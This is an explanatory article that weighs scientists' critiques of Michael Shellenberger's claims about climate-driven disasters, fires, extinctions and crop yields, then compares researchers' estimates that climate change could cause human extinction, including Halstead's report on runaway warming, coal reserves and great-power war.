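According to Scientific American's *Climate Denial Spreads on Facebook as Scientists Face Restrictions*, Facebook had earlier dropped a "false" label from another climate article, whose backers said a "conservative contact" inside the company had helped.

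Climate Feedback also made a mistake that autumn. Facebook had marked as misleading a video on California's fires in which the broadcaster John Stossel interviewed Shellenberger. Stossel (2020), in *Phony Fact-Checking on Forest Fires*, reports that he rang two of the scientists listed as reviewers and found that neither had seen the video. The page linked to it criticised a claim that climate change played no part in the fires, but Stossel had said in the video that climate change had made things worse. After he complained, Climate Feedback watched the video and kept the label, and both scientists agreed that the video downplayed climate change. Stossel's complaint about the procedure was fair, but it does not make Shellenberger's claims about fires more accurate.

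### "Climate change is not making natural disasters worse"

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist then at the Breakthrough Institute, called Shellenberger's claim that climate change is not making natural disasters worse "patently false" because researchers had clearly linked climate change to extreme heat, drought and heavy rain. Shellenberger replied that his critics were confusing weather with disasters. He told the fact-checking site Snopes that by "worse" he meant more deaths or more economic damage, and that if extreme weather was intensifying, "there remains the question of whether it matters". His wording has also shifted. In *An environmentalist's apology*, published in *The Spectator*, he wrote that climate change is "not definitively" making disasters worse.

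Emanuel argued that the claim fails even on Shellenberger's definition. Deaths from floods, droughts and storms have fallen steeply since 1900 because of better warnings, evacuations and shelters. In 1970 a storm killed as many as 500,000 people in Bangladesh. Later storms were at least as severe, but shelters saved many people. If climate change were making storms deadlier, deaths would still fall, but more slowly than without it.

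Suppose that shelters and warnings cut the deaths from a typical storm by 95%, while climate change made each storm 20% more dangerous. Deaths would fall by 94%, rather than the 95% they would have fallen without climate change. Nobody can observe a world without climate change, so the death toll alone is not enough to tell whether storms got worse or whether climate change is killing more people. It does support Shellenberger's more modest claim that protection has so far outpaced the hazards.

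The figures for economic damage are harder to interpret. Shellenberger told Zuckerberg that "nobody denies" that the cost of disasters, adjusted for growing wealth, has stayed flat. Emanuel disputed this three days after the letter appeared, saying that weather damage had risen greatly as a share of the world economy, though he accepted that people moving to risky coasts might explain the rise. Pielke, Shellenberger's main authority, argues in *Disasters Cost More Than Ever* that losses are growing "because we have more to lose".

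Pielke found no statistical evidence that disasters were getting worse, but Shellenberger claimed that they were not getting worse. Michael Tobis, a climate writer, calls this mistaking absence of evidence for evidence of absence in *Shellenberger's op-ad* (2020). He also questions whether dividing losses by economic output is the right test. Rich countries have more to lose, but they also build more solidly, so adjusted losses could stay flat even as the hazard grew. Pielke conceded in 2020 that his methods might underestimate past-to-present losses, according to Snopes' *Shellenberger's Optimistic, Viral Take on Climate Future Challenged by Scientists He Cites* (2020).

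Counting disasters does not settle the matter. Jennifer Francis, a reviewer for Science Feedback, said that weather-related disasters had tripled since the 1980s. Pielke's count, which Reason published, fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2021. Researchers consider the records since 2000 the most reliable, so better reporting may account for part of the increase Francis cited. The period from 2000 to 2021 is also short for identifying a trend.

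### The hazards one by one

Emanuel therefore recommended looking at the weather itself. Scientists do this partly through attribution, which estimates how much climate change altered the odds or strength of an event. Usually they compare model simulations of today's climate with simulations of a climate without human emissions. If a heatwave occurs five times as often in the simulations of today's climate, they conclude that emissions made it five times as likely.

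In its sixth assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC was much more certain about some hazards than others. The table lists its findings, with the strongest evidence first.

| Hazard | What the IPCC found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat | More frequent and more intense over most land since the 1950s, mainly because of human influence | Virtually certain that it has increased; high confidence in the cause |
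| Heavy rain | More frequent and more intense over most land with good records | High confidence in the increase; human influence is likely the main cause |
| Tropical storms | A larger share now reach the strongest categories; no clear long-term trend in the total number | Likely for the share; low confidence for the number |
| Drought in soils and crops | Worse in some regions, partly because of human influence | Medium confidence |
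| Fire weather (hot, dry and windy conditions) | More common in some regions of every inhabited continent | Medium confidence |

The IPCC also estimated that, in a world about one degree warmer than in 1850-1900, a hot spell that used to come once in ten years now comes about 2.8 times in ten years, and a day of heavy rain that used to be equally rare comes 1.3 times.

Trends in strong storms are hard to detect because such storms are rare and good records are short. An older article on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, reported that storms with winds of at least 200 kilometres an hour had doubled in number and those above 250 had tripled, but warned that better observation might explain some of this. Emanuel (2025), in *Critique of Chapter 6 “Extreme Weather” in the DOE review*, discusses a draft report for the US Department of Energy that looked for trends in such records. He agrees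 that a trend in rare events is extremely difficult to detect, but criticises the report for searching without theory and models. In his view, the lack of a clear trend in hurricanes is weak evidence that warming leaves them unchanged.

In the book, Shellenberger says only that climate change has not increased "many types" of extreme weather. That claim is easier to defend, since reviewers also found no detectable influence on tornadoes, among other types. But he gives the reader little sense of how strong the evidence on heat and heavy rain already was in 2020.

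### The two claims about fire

The claim that "fires have declined 25% around the world since 2003" is roughly true of the area burned. The main reason is that farmers have taken over grassland and savanna, especially in Africa, and burn less of it. Stefan Doerr, a fire researcher at Swansea University, pointed out that the area burned has grown in places such as the western United States and Canada, where fires burn more intensely. According to one study that Hausfather cited, climate change may have reduced burning in the tropics by making them wetter, while raising the risk farther from the equator.

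Shellenberger told Snopes he was "absolutely not" linking the statistic to climate change. When the interviewer asked why, in that case, it was on a list of facts that would "sound like 'climate denialism'", he conceded that he could see why people read it that way.

He also wrote that wood fuel and new houses, "not climate change", explain the worsening fires in California and Australia. Fuel and houses matter, but so does heat. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at UCLA, reported that extreme fire weather in California became more than twice as frequent between 1979 and 2018. Hausfather cited a 2016 study in which researchers blamed climate change for over half of the increased dryness of western forests and for doubling the area that burned. Bliss cited a finding that climate change made Australia's 2019-20 fire season at least 30% more likely.

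The answer also depends on the part of California. Jon Keeley, the government fire scientist Shellenberger relies on, told Snopes that there is "no single story about fire". Along the southern coast, people affect fire in so many ways, through power lines, new suburbs and changes to the vegetation, that Keeley could not find a climate signal. Forests further inland are different. The IPCC concluded in 2022 that human-caused climate change had driven the growth of fires in the forests of western North America, and that other causes could be stronger elsewhere.

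Shellenberger's book is closer to this than his essay is. In the book, he writes that California's fire season is two to three months longer than it was fifty years ago. The sentence about California and Australia does not appear in the *Spectator* version of the essay.

### "Humans are not causing a 'sixth mass extinction'"

This claim depends on how "mass extinction" is defined. In each of the five great extinctions in the fossil record, roughly three-quarters or more of all species died out. Gerardo Ceballos, an ecologist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, and his colleagues estimated in 2015 that nearly 200 vertebrate species had gone extinct in a century. At the natural rate, that would have taken about 10,000 years. Ceballos concludes that a sixth mass extinction has begun.

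Others accept that the extinction rate is high but reject the label "mass extinction". Chris Thomas, a biologist at the University of York, told Snopes that losses would have to continue at today's rate for tens of thousands of years to match the five earlier mass extinctions. The palaeontologist Doug Erwin told Tobis that "we're not in a mass extinction yet", though he thought humanity would reach one if it carried on long enough.

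In his letter to Zuckerberg, Shellenberger quotes Josef Settele, a co-chair of the UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES, who had told him it was not scientifically accurate to say that humans were causing a sixth mass extinction. Shellenberger overstates his case when he adds that all the major scientific bodies "reject strongly" the idea. In a 2018 report, IPBES had written that land degradation was "pushing the planet towards a sixth mass species extinction".

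Shellenberger's evidence is weaker than his literal claim. He cites a 2011 paper to show that researchers had overestimated extinctions from habitat loss, but the paper also states that a sixth mass extinction "might already be upon us or imminent". He also argues that the biodiversity of islands has doubled because new species have arrived. Gleick (2020) objects in *Bad science and bad arguments abound in 'Apocalypse Never' by Michael Shellenberger* that this measure would count the geologically sudden loss of ten bird species found nowhere else as a gain if twenty common ones moved in. Shellenberger replied that he does discuss the damage done by invasive species, such as the stoats, dogs and cats that kill New Zealand's penguins. He does, but the number of species on an island still does not measure how many survive worldwide.

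### Crop yields and the FAO

Shellenberger writes that, according to the FAO, the UN's food agency, crop yields "will increase significantly, under a wide range of climate scenarios". Peter Gleick, a water and climate scientist, called this a misrepresentation and quoted the FAO's warning that climate change was already reducing yields and would probably do more damage later in the century. Shellenberger answered that there was no contradiction, because better farming outweighs the harm.

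He is mostly right about that. The IPCC similarly found in 2022 that farm productivity had grown over the past fifty years, but that climate change had slowed the growth. Tobis criticized the list as a whole but thought this claim plausible and saw "too much public alarm" about food. He added that the claim depends on trade continuing to work.

Gleick has a point about the word "will", because the FAO was describing possible futures and named climate as one of the main uncertainties. Shellenberger also cites an editorial by Eric Holt-Giménez and his co-authors for the claim that there is already enough food for ten billion people. Holt-Giménez told Snopes that Shellenberger had misunderstood or mischaracterised the editorial, in which he and his co-authors asked whether conventional farming could feed ten billion people by 2050 and answered with "an unsustainable maybe".

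### Gleick's other charges

Gleick's review is the harshest by a scientist. "What is new in here isn't right, and what is right isn't new," he writes. He accuses Shellenberger of attacking straw men, above all the idea that scientists say climate change causes fires and floods, when most say it influences them. For instance, Shellenberger quotes *The New York Times* as reporting that the 2019 Amazon fires "were not caused by climate change". Two sentences later, the reporter wrote that climate change can make fires worse. Shellenberger replies that he never denied an influence and only thinks other factors outweigh it. That is true of the book, but his essay does deny an influence when it says "not climate change".

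Their dispute over nuclear power is more evenly matched. Shellenberger accuses the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren of blurring the difference between reactors and bombs, because they wrote in 1977 that a large reactor holds over a thousand times the long-lived radioactivity of the Hiroshima bomb. Gleick found that they had written just before this that such a reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb. Shellenberger asks why they would mention Hiroshima unless to frighten people. They may well have wanted readers to associate reactors with bombs, but his book leaves out that they had ruled out a nuclear explosion.

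In another exchange, Gleick's evidence is weaker than Shellenberger's. Shellenberger says that Holdren and the Ehrlichs claimed in the 1970s that fossil fuels were scarce. Gleick quotes Holdren as saying that the world is running out of "environment", not energy. According to Shellenberger, the quotation comes from a 2003 book, so it cannot show what Holdren thought in the 1970s.

Gleick also objects to the book's attacks on people's motives. Shellenberger suggests that readers ask whether activists, journalists and IPCC scientists who predict an apocalypse "are motivated by love for humanity or something closer to its opposite". He denies that this is personal and says he is criticising the ideology of "lost souls" in the grip of a religion, but asking whether people hate humanity is plainly a question about them.

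Much of Shellenberger's reply to Gleick is a history of Malthusianism, from the Irish famine to American environmentalists of the 1970s. It answers one of Gleick's weakest claims, that if Malthusians were wrong, they would merely have improved the world. Policies based on a mistaken fear of scarcity can hurt people, as when officials withhold food aid or lenders refuse to fund dams, but this history has no bearing on whether heatwaves are getting worse.

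### Uncertainty and "unscientific" scenarios

Gleick says Shellenberger confuses two meanings of "uncertainty" when he dismisses many tipping-point scenarios as "unscientific". In ordinary speech the word means not knowing, but scientists use it to mean a range of possible outcomes, some more likely than others. Emanuel, in *Climate Science and Climate Risk*, compares scientific uncertainty to that of a weather forecaster, who isn't admitting ignorance by giving a 70% chance of rain.

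Gleick adds that the worst outcomes lie in what statisticians call a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are more likely than under a normal curve. He quotes the late climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who argued that governments should consider cutting emissions because scientists "cannot rule out such catastrophic outcomes at a high level of confidence".

Shellenberger replied that he had never claimed anyone could rule out extreme scenarios. He meant that they were too uncertain to count as science, "which is exactly why IPCC does not take such scenarios seriously". Yet in his testimony to Congress that January, he had cited the IPCC's estimates of how fast Greenland might melt and how likely the Atlantic circulation was to shut down, so the IPCC had evidently taken those two scenarios seriously enough to assess them.

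Weather forecasters can check thousands of past predictions against what happened the next day. Nobody can do this for the collapse of an ice sheet under modern warming, so any probability for it relies more on models and judgement. This limit to the comparison helps Shellenberger, because it is a good reason to distrust a precise figure. But if experts can't tell whether the chance of a disaster is one in a hundred or one in ten, it would be strange to plan as if it were zero. Saying "we can't rule it out" also doesn't show how likely the disaster is, and Gleick offers no estimate.

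### Growth, poverty and renewable energy

In the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Bliss objects to Shellenberger's politics as much as to his science. Bliss argues that Shellenberger trusts scientific bodies when they suit him, calling the IPCC "prestigious" when it describes no apocalypse and accusing it of apocalyptic press releases when it sounds worried. Bliss also finds little in the book about why some countries are poor, mainly a mention of colonialism in the Congo and the suggestion that hot weather makes it hard to work. And he thinks Shellenberger credits washing machines and factories with freedoms that women and minorities had to fight for.

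Bliss objects on economic grounds to the ecomodernist idea that people can spare nature by using more energy on less land, arguing that more energy brings more growth, which brings more mining and emissions. Sometimes, Bliss adds, the damage moves elsewhere. Vermont's forests have grown back largely because its food now comes from enormous farms further west.

This is a serious problem for Shellenberger, though Bliss may be too pessimistic about emissions. Hausfather, who does not defend the essay, counted 18 rich countries whose emissions had fallen for a sustained period. He found the progress encouraging even after accounting for the goods those countries import. But he noted that rich countries as a group still emitted about 25% more than in the mid-1970s, so Shellenberger's examples of Britain, France and Germany are not typical.

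In *Shellenberger’s 'Apocalypse Never' doesn’t offer constructive proposals for solutions*, Robert Brecha, a physicist at the University of Dayton, finds it strange that Shellenberger is so optimistic about technology but so pessimistic about renewables. He points out that batteries became almost 90% cheaper in a decade, which Shellenberger calls "gradual". Brecha also questions Shellenberger's estimate that adapting to four degrees of warming would cost only a few per cent of world output, because the models behind it deal with small changes and four degrees is far outside anything humans have experienced. He adds that if the models are right, holding warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees would cost even less.

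### Favourable reviews

John Tierney, in *The Wall Street Journal*, praised the book for "lucidly blending research data and policy analysis" with stories of people in poor countries. A reviewer for *The Independent Review*, a free-market journal, listed it among the climate books he thought "quite good". John Horgan wrote in *Scientific American* that it had cheered him up when he badly needed it. He was uncomfortable with its enthusiasm for nuclear power, and complained that Shellenberger was not optimistic enough, since people could surely manage with other technologies if nuclear power proved too expensive.

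Some scientists also praised the book. Tom Wigley, a prominent climate scientist, wrote that it "may be the most important book on the environment ever written". His praise makes it hard to present the dispute as Shellenberger against climate science as a whole. But praise written for a book cover does not verify the book's claims. Emanuel had recommended the book and then called one of Shellenberger's central statements indefensible.

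### Which mistakes matter

Many of the mistakes are serious in a book about energy policy but have no bearing on whether civilisation will survive. Shellenberger says that generating electricity from gas takes 25 to 50 times less water than from coal, but Gleick found a factor of about two or less in the source Shellenberger cites. Shellenberger also claims that running the world entirely on renewables would take a hundred times as much land as energy uses today. According to Hausfather, solar power needs 3.6 times as much land as fossil fuels, and wind power 5.8 times as much.

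Shellenberger's errors about fires and heatwaves matter more, because he uses those claims to argue that climate change deserves less concern. A reader who accepted every correction would worry more about summers in California but would still have no reason to expect human extinction.

Shellenberger's forecast that warming will peak between two and three degrees bears more directly on the book's main conclusion. Hausfather told Snopes that he had seen nobody claim the world would stay near two degrees without "concerted policies". He and Justin Ritchie, whose work Shellenberger had used, expected about three degrees if governments did nothing more. If the lower end of the range depends on strong climate policy, it can't also be evidence that the problem was never very serious. Shellenberger's dismissal of tipping points also affects the main conclusion, because it leaves out the outcomes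 that would be hardest to survive.

Even so, several critics shared his objection to predictions that the world will end. Brecha accepted that claims of the planet's destruction by 2030 "do not hold up to scrutiny". Bliss admitted that his first draft had been "all about how Shellenberger is bad and wrong", and that the book contains challenging truths for environmentalists, including that wealth has helped protect people from disasters. Hausfather thought it "useful to push back" against predictions of human extinction and said that scientists could do more of this themselves, but that playing down the real risks was "deeply problematic and counterproductive". Gleick conceded less. He accepted that nobody can prove an apocalyptic future will happen, but wrote that if those who put their faith in growth and technology are wrong, "apocalyptic outcomes are indeed a real possibility".

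## The estimates that put extinction risk from climate change very low

Several researchers who study existential risk agree with Shellenberger that climate change is very unlikely to end humanity, but they want governments to do more about it. Shellenberger bases his conclusion on falling death tolls and growing wealth, while these researchers ask what it would take to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and how likely that is.

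Most of the people who made these estimates have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. Many are longtermists, who hold that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. To a longtermist, a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills nearly everyone, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

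### What each estimate counts

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next 100 years. He gave the same figure for nuclear war, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). His estimate for engineered pandemics was higher, at 1 in 30, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) note in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field.

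Ord told the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that when he started the book he thought he could rule out the kind of runaway warming that reshaped Venus. He found very good papers arguing that it could not happen on Earth, but nothing that settled the matter.

Ord has since become less worried, though he gives no new numerical estimate of the risk. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he explains that emissions are heading for the lower half of the range that scientists once considered. Researchers have also narrowed their estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, which makes the hottest outcomes less likely. He points out that the first change came from people's actions, while the second only showed that the risk had been lower all along.

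John Halstead, a researcher who helped set up a climate fund for philanthropists, made the most detailed attempt to estimate the risk. He wrote *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2023), a report of several hundred pages first released in 2022, as research for a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He finds it hard to justify a figure above 1 in 100,000 for the direct risk of extinction over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he finds it hard to justify a figure above 1 in 1,000.

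In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill considers seven to ten degrees of warming. He expects enormous harm to poor countries in the tropics and calls it "a colossal injustice", but finds it hard to see how even this could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation (quoted in Schliesser, 2022, *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*).

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, supposes that the risk of climate change causing extinction by itself is something like 1 in 10,000. It guesses that climate change adds at most ten times that risk by worsening other dangers.

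By far the highest figure comes from a project also linked to MacAskill's book. In *Superforecasting long-term risks and climate change*, Urtubey (2022) describes how a foundation hired "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, to answer 22 questions about the climate. Nearly all of them thought catastrophe was possible but not extinction. Yet their combined forecast gave a 1% chance that humanity will die out by 2100 with climate change as a necessary cause.

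| Source | Estimate | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 1 in 1,000 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe from climate change |
| Halstead, direct | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 | All time | Extinction through direct effects |
| Halstead, indirect | About 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 | None given with the figure | Existential catastrophe through other dangers, chiefly war |
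| 80,000 Hours, direct | About 1 in 10,000 | None given with the figure | Extinction from climate change by itself |
| 80,000 Hours, indirect | At most about 1 in 1,000 | None given with the figure | Climate change's contribution to other existential risks |
| Superforecasters | 1 in 100 | By 2100 | Extinction that would not have happened without climate change |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, partly because people counted different things. If a drought led to a war and the war led to extinction, the superforecasters would include it, while Halstead's direct figure would not. But his indirect figure does include such chains and is still a thousand times lower than theirs, so careful people can disagree enormously even on the same question. Forecasters have little practice with very small probabilities, and a few high answers can pull up a combined forecast, so the 1%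 may be too high.

None of these writers thinks a low risk of extinction makes climate change a minor problem. Halstead calls it one of the most important problems in the world and wants governments to spend more on it. He also questions Shellenberger's reassurance that people will be richer and so better protected. He writes that many poor countries have never had a sustained rise in living standards, and that a significant share of people there may end up worse off than they are today.

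### Heat, hunger and the sea

To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Extreme heat might seem the most likely way for climate change to do this.

Scientists measure dangerous heat with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. Evaporation cools the cloth, much as sweat cools skin, so the reading is far below the ordinary temperature in dry air and equal to it in fully humid air. Once the wet-bulb temperature reaches about 35°C, roughly the temperature of human skin, sweating can no longer remove the body's heat. Even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water would die within hours. Air at 45°C and 50% humidity reaches roughly this limit. Many people, especially the old and those who work outdoors, would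 die well below it.

A 2010 study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber found that with 12 degrees of warming, most people would face lethal heat at times if they stayed where they live now. 80,000 Hours estimates that 13 degrees would make outdoor work impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in regions that are now temperate. But people could move to higher latitudes and altitudes, where heat would stay below the lethal limit, and others could survive with air conditioning. Halstead therefore doubts that even this much heat would kill everyone.

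He reasons similarly about food. He calculates that ten degrees of warming would not push the main farming regions past the temperatures that kill crops, and that it would take more than 20 degrees to destroy their harvests completely. 80,000 Hours, however, thinks that more than ten degrees would probably destroy farming in India. One expert it consulted guessed that hundreds of millions of people would die in a world 13 degrees warmer, mostly from drought and failed harvests.

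Rising seas could not drown everyone either. If all the polar ice melted, sea level would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty of the world's major cities, but most land would stay dry. The melting would also take many centuries. Tokyo sank about four metres in the twentieth century, and its people adapted.

Farming would probably survive if ecosystems collapsed, too. By one estimate, losing all pollinators would cut agricultural output by about 10%. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, argue that civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as losing 90% of biodiversity happened.

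Each of these arguments addresses one danger at a time. Moving north to escape the heat is more plausible if people's governments still function and northern countries let them in. Whether those conditions hold would greatly affect how many people die, but it would have less effect on the risk of extinction, which requires that no viable group survives anywhere.

### Runaway warming

A runaway greenhouse effect could leave nowhere on Earth for people to survive. Normally a planet that warms radiates more heat into space, and this eventually stops the warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. If enough water evaporates, the air blocks so much heat that the surface can keep warming without any more heat escaping to space. As long as the planet absorbs more energy from sunlight than it can radiate, the temperature rises until the oceans have evaporated. Venus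 may once have had an ocean, and its surface is now at 462°C.

A "moist greenhouse" is less extreme. By Halstead's figures, it begins when the average surface temperature reaches about 66 degrees, compared with 15 today. Water vapour then rises high enough for sunlight to split it, and the hydrogen escapes into space. The oceans would take many millions of years to disappear this way, and the slow weathering of rocks would probably remove the extra carbon dioxide first. This would not help people, because crops would die almost everywhere at 66 degrees.

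Halstead argues that burning fossil fuels cannot set off a runaway greenhouse effect. In climate models, a runaway requires at least 3,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air. The level was about 415 ppm when he wrote, and he estimates that burning three trillion tonnes of carbon, the most people could plausibly extract, would raise it to about 1,600 ppm. A rough calculation supports his conclusion, since even if the oceans and plants absorbed none of the carbon dioxide, burning that much carbon would add only about 1,400 ppm, for a total of roughly 1,800.

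One expert Halstead consulted put the chance of a runaway or moist greenhouse at 10% if people burned all fossil fuels. Halstead thinks this is far too high, given the models and the Earth's history, but he uses it in one of his calculations.

### Hot periods in the deep past

Halstead reports that the Earth has several times been at least 17 degrees warmer than now without a runaway greenhouse effect. He also finds that hot periods and rapid warming have not caused ecological disaster since the Cretaceous period began 145 million years ago. For example, when the planet warmed by some five degrees about 56 million years ago, many species of tiny organisms on the deep-sea floor died out, but there was no mass extinction on land.

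Earlier warmings were far more destructive. About 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period, huge volcanic eruptions heated the planet, and the oceans became more acidic and lost oxygen. Around 90% of marine species died out. Halstead discusses the theory that conditions at the time made life more vulnerable. Most land was joined in a single continent, Pangaea, which may have been slow to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the eruptions released other harmful gases.

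This theory has to explain away the worst cases. A critic of the report objected that Halstead was too confident in the theory, citing 2021 research which found that larger and faster temperature changes were associated with more extinctions, mostly among sea animals, over hundreds of millions of years. Halstead replied that the last 160 million years provide a lot of evidence, that carbon dioxide mainly kills sea life, and that the warming now considered likely is far smaller than the Permian warming.

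The speed of warming is a bigger difficulty. The warming of 56 million years ago took between 3,000 and 20,000 years, so it averaged less than 0.2 degrees a century even if it took only 3,000. The world has warmed by nearly a degree since 1980, more than ten times as fast. Species that could move or evolve then may not have time to do so now.

The fossil record also provides no evidence about farming. Wild plants and animals could do well in a climate where farmers could not feed eight billion people. The ancient hot periods are therefore good evidence that the Earth would remain habitable, but much weaker evidence that civilisation would survive.

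### Burning all the coal

Halstead's worst case begins with the amount of carbon in the ground. Reserves, which companies could extract profitably today, hold about 900 billion tonnes of carbon. Resources, which include deposits that people might exploit one day, hold more than 12 trillion tonnes, nearly all of it in coal. People have released about 460 billion tonnes since the Industrial Revolution.

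Some researchers have modelled what would happen if people burned all 12 trillion tonnes. Halstead objects that people could not extract most of it. Miners typically recover about 80% of the coal near the surface, 50% from underground seams, and as little as 20% from some deposits. Much of the remaining coal lies in narrow seams more than a kilometre down. Estimates of the recoverable amount range from one to three trillion tonnes of carbon.

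Even that would probably require underground coal gasification. Engineers drill into a coal seam, burn it at 500 to 900 degrees, and draw off the gas through other wells. They have been trying to make the process commercial for more than a century, but most trials have lasted only days or weeks. A 1997 pilot project in Spain ended with a collapse and an explosion. To burn everything, people would have to perfect this technology while making little progress with solar panels and batteries, which already receive far more support.

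If people burned all three trillion tonnes anyway, it would take about 400 years. Halstead estimates that this would most likely warm the world by seven degrees, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5.

He then calculates the direct risk of extinction in three ways. Two start from his own rough guess that the chance of people ever burning it all is 1 in 500,000. In the first, he multiplies this by the expert's 10% chance of a runaway or moist greenhouse and gets 1 in 5 million. In the second, he assumes that about ten degrees of warming would kill everyone, though he doubts it would. He multiplies his guess by the one-in-six chance of warming close to that level and gets 1 in 3 million.

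The third calculation concerns clouds. Some models suggest that above 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, the clouds that shade the oceans could break up, adding about eight degrees of warming. Halstead puts the chance of passing that level at about 1 in 100,000, assumes a 50% chance that the models are right, and supposes that everyone would die. The resulting extinction risk is 1 in 200,000.

These results depend almost entirely on the guesses about emissions. If the chance of burning everything were 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 500,000, the first two would be 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6,000. The guess about clouds is also hard to reconcile with another of Halstead's figures. He puts the chance of SSP5-8.5, the successor to the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, at closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100. In that scenario, carbon dioxide passes 1,100 ppm by 2100 and is still rising fast, so it would soon pass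 1,200 ppm unless people then cut emissions sharply.

Replacing 1 in 100,000 with 1 in 1,000 in the third calculation gives 1 in 2,000. This is a poor estimate of extinction risk because it still assumes that nobody could survive, whereas Halstead thinks it plausible that hundreds of millions would die. But it shows that his upper limit of 1 in 100,000 is less secure than it looks. There is a strong case, based on physics and geography, that people could survive, but the exact odds are mostly guesswork.

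### War between great powers

Peter Kalmus, the NASA scientist, had worried that climate change might help cause a nuclear war. Halstead tries to estimate that kind of risk. He considers war between major powers the most dangerous, because they have the most destructive weapons.

He thinks the most likely route begins with damage to farming in poor countries, which could cause civil conflict that then spreads across borders. There is some evidence that countries in civil conflict get into more military disputes with their neighbours. Most researchers accept Shellenberger's point that poverty and weak government have so far mattered more than climate, but they disagree strongly about the future.

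Halstead finds it hard to see how climate change could be an important cause of war between the United States and either China or Russia. In debate, he named other causes, such as one power overtaking another, commitments to defend contested places like Taiwan, and false alarms of a nuclear attack. He thinks climate change could matter more to conflict between India and Pakistan or India and China, though less than their existing disputes.

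To turn this into a probability, one needs at least the chance of a great-power war, the share of that chance due to climate change, and the chance that such a war would destroy humanity's prospects. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of war is one in three, climate change accounts for a hundredth of that chance, and one such war in 300 ends in existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90,000, close to Halstead's best guess. If climate change accounted for a tenth of the chance of war, and one war in 30 ended in existential catastrophe, the result would be 1 in 900, slightly above the level he struggles to exceed.

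History gives some guidance on how often great powers fight, but little for the period since nuclear weapons were invented. Research on climate and conflict deals mostly with civil wars, so the share of great-power war due to climate change is largely a guess. No war has ever ended civilisation worldwide, so the last input is also a guess. Halstead admits that there is "essentially no literature" on many of these considerations and warns that his model could give a false sense of precision. He defends it by arguing that people who refuse to give numbers still judge which risks matter, and that numbers make it easier to see where they disagree.

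### The objections, and Halstead's replies

Other effective altruists argued with Halstead at length online. One critic with experience in mathematical modelling pointed out that most economic models of climate damage leave out war and mass migration, so they can't be used to estimate how likely either is to cause a collapse. Halstead agreed that the models omit indirect risks. But he argued that war and mass migration would have to start with some large direct harm, such as failed harvests, and that the models project modest direct harms.

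This is a reasonable answer if harm spreads roughly in proportion to its size, but small events can start wars. The 1914 assassination in Sarajevo, which led to the First World War, directly killed two people. Halstead also argues that, as a rule, dangers with larger direct effects have larger indirect effects, so engineered pandemics should outrank climate change in both. Several people replied that nobody had shown any fixed relation between the two, so climate change could still make other dangers much worse.

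ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins raise a similar difficulty in their review, which is that many of the dangers they discuss would be unlikely to wipe out humanity on their own but could do much more harm in combination. They note that nuclear war, for example, would probably not kill everyone but would leave survivors much less able to cope with anything else.

Halstead said that much of his report was already about chains of this kind, leading from climate change to civil conflict and then to war between states. His critics thought such chains too neat, and suspected that in a closely connected world many smaller failures could add up. Halstead answered that the world was poorer and less able to cope in 1980, yet its weather disasters did not cause a general collapse. If climate change posed a large risk of this sort, he said, so would badly priced water, antibiotic resistance and the war on drugs,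 and doom would be almost certain.

One critic accepted that many such problems add to the risk. He also said that if the chance of a worldwide breakdown were, say, 5% a century, there would be no reason to expect one to have happened already, since the economy has not been so closely connected for long. That is correct, but it also means that nobody can infer from the lack of a breakdown so far whether the chance is 5% or a tiny fraction of that.

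This was at bottom a disagreement about the burden of proof. The same critic thought anyone who says something will not cause an existential catastrophe needs stronger evidence than someone who says it plausibly could. Halstead wanted a specific account of how the catastrophe would happen. The critic's rule is sensible for deciding what to study, but it would almost never allow a danger to be ruled out. Halstead's demand works well for familiar dangers and less well for ones nobody has thought of yet.

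When 80,000 Hours published its findings, one reader objected to the focus on extinction, saying that "essentially no serious researcher" thinks there is a significant chance of climate change directly killing everyone. Halstead replied that much of the public does fear this, so the fear was worth addressing. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, more than half of young people agreed that climate change has doomed humanity.

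An estimate of extinction risk can also leave out enormous disasters. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a study in which a nuclear war between India and Pakistan kills more than two billion people, mainly because smoke blocks the sunlight and crops fail, though another research team expects much less smoke. That would be a global catastrophe by Kemp and colleagues' definition, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. Halstead does consider that survivors of a war or a pandemic would have to rebuild in a harsher climate.

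### The argument in 2025

The blog Bentham's Bulldog brought the report to a wider audience in 2025. Its summary, *What The Most Detailed Report Ever Compiled On Existential Risks From Climate Change Found*, concludes that the odds of climate change killing everyone are "very near zero" and accuses leading Democrats of outrageous hyperbole. The blogger stresses that 19 experts vetted the report, but Halstead thanked them for comments and criticism and said that the views were his own. The experts included climate scientists and a member of Extinction Rebellion. Like Halstead, the blogger expects climate change to kill many millions of people and wants more action on it.

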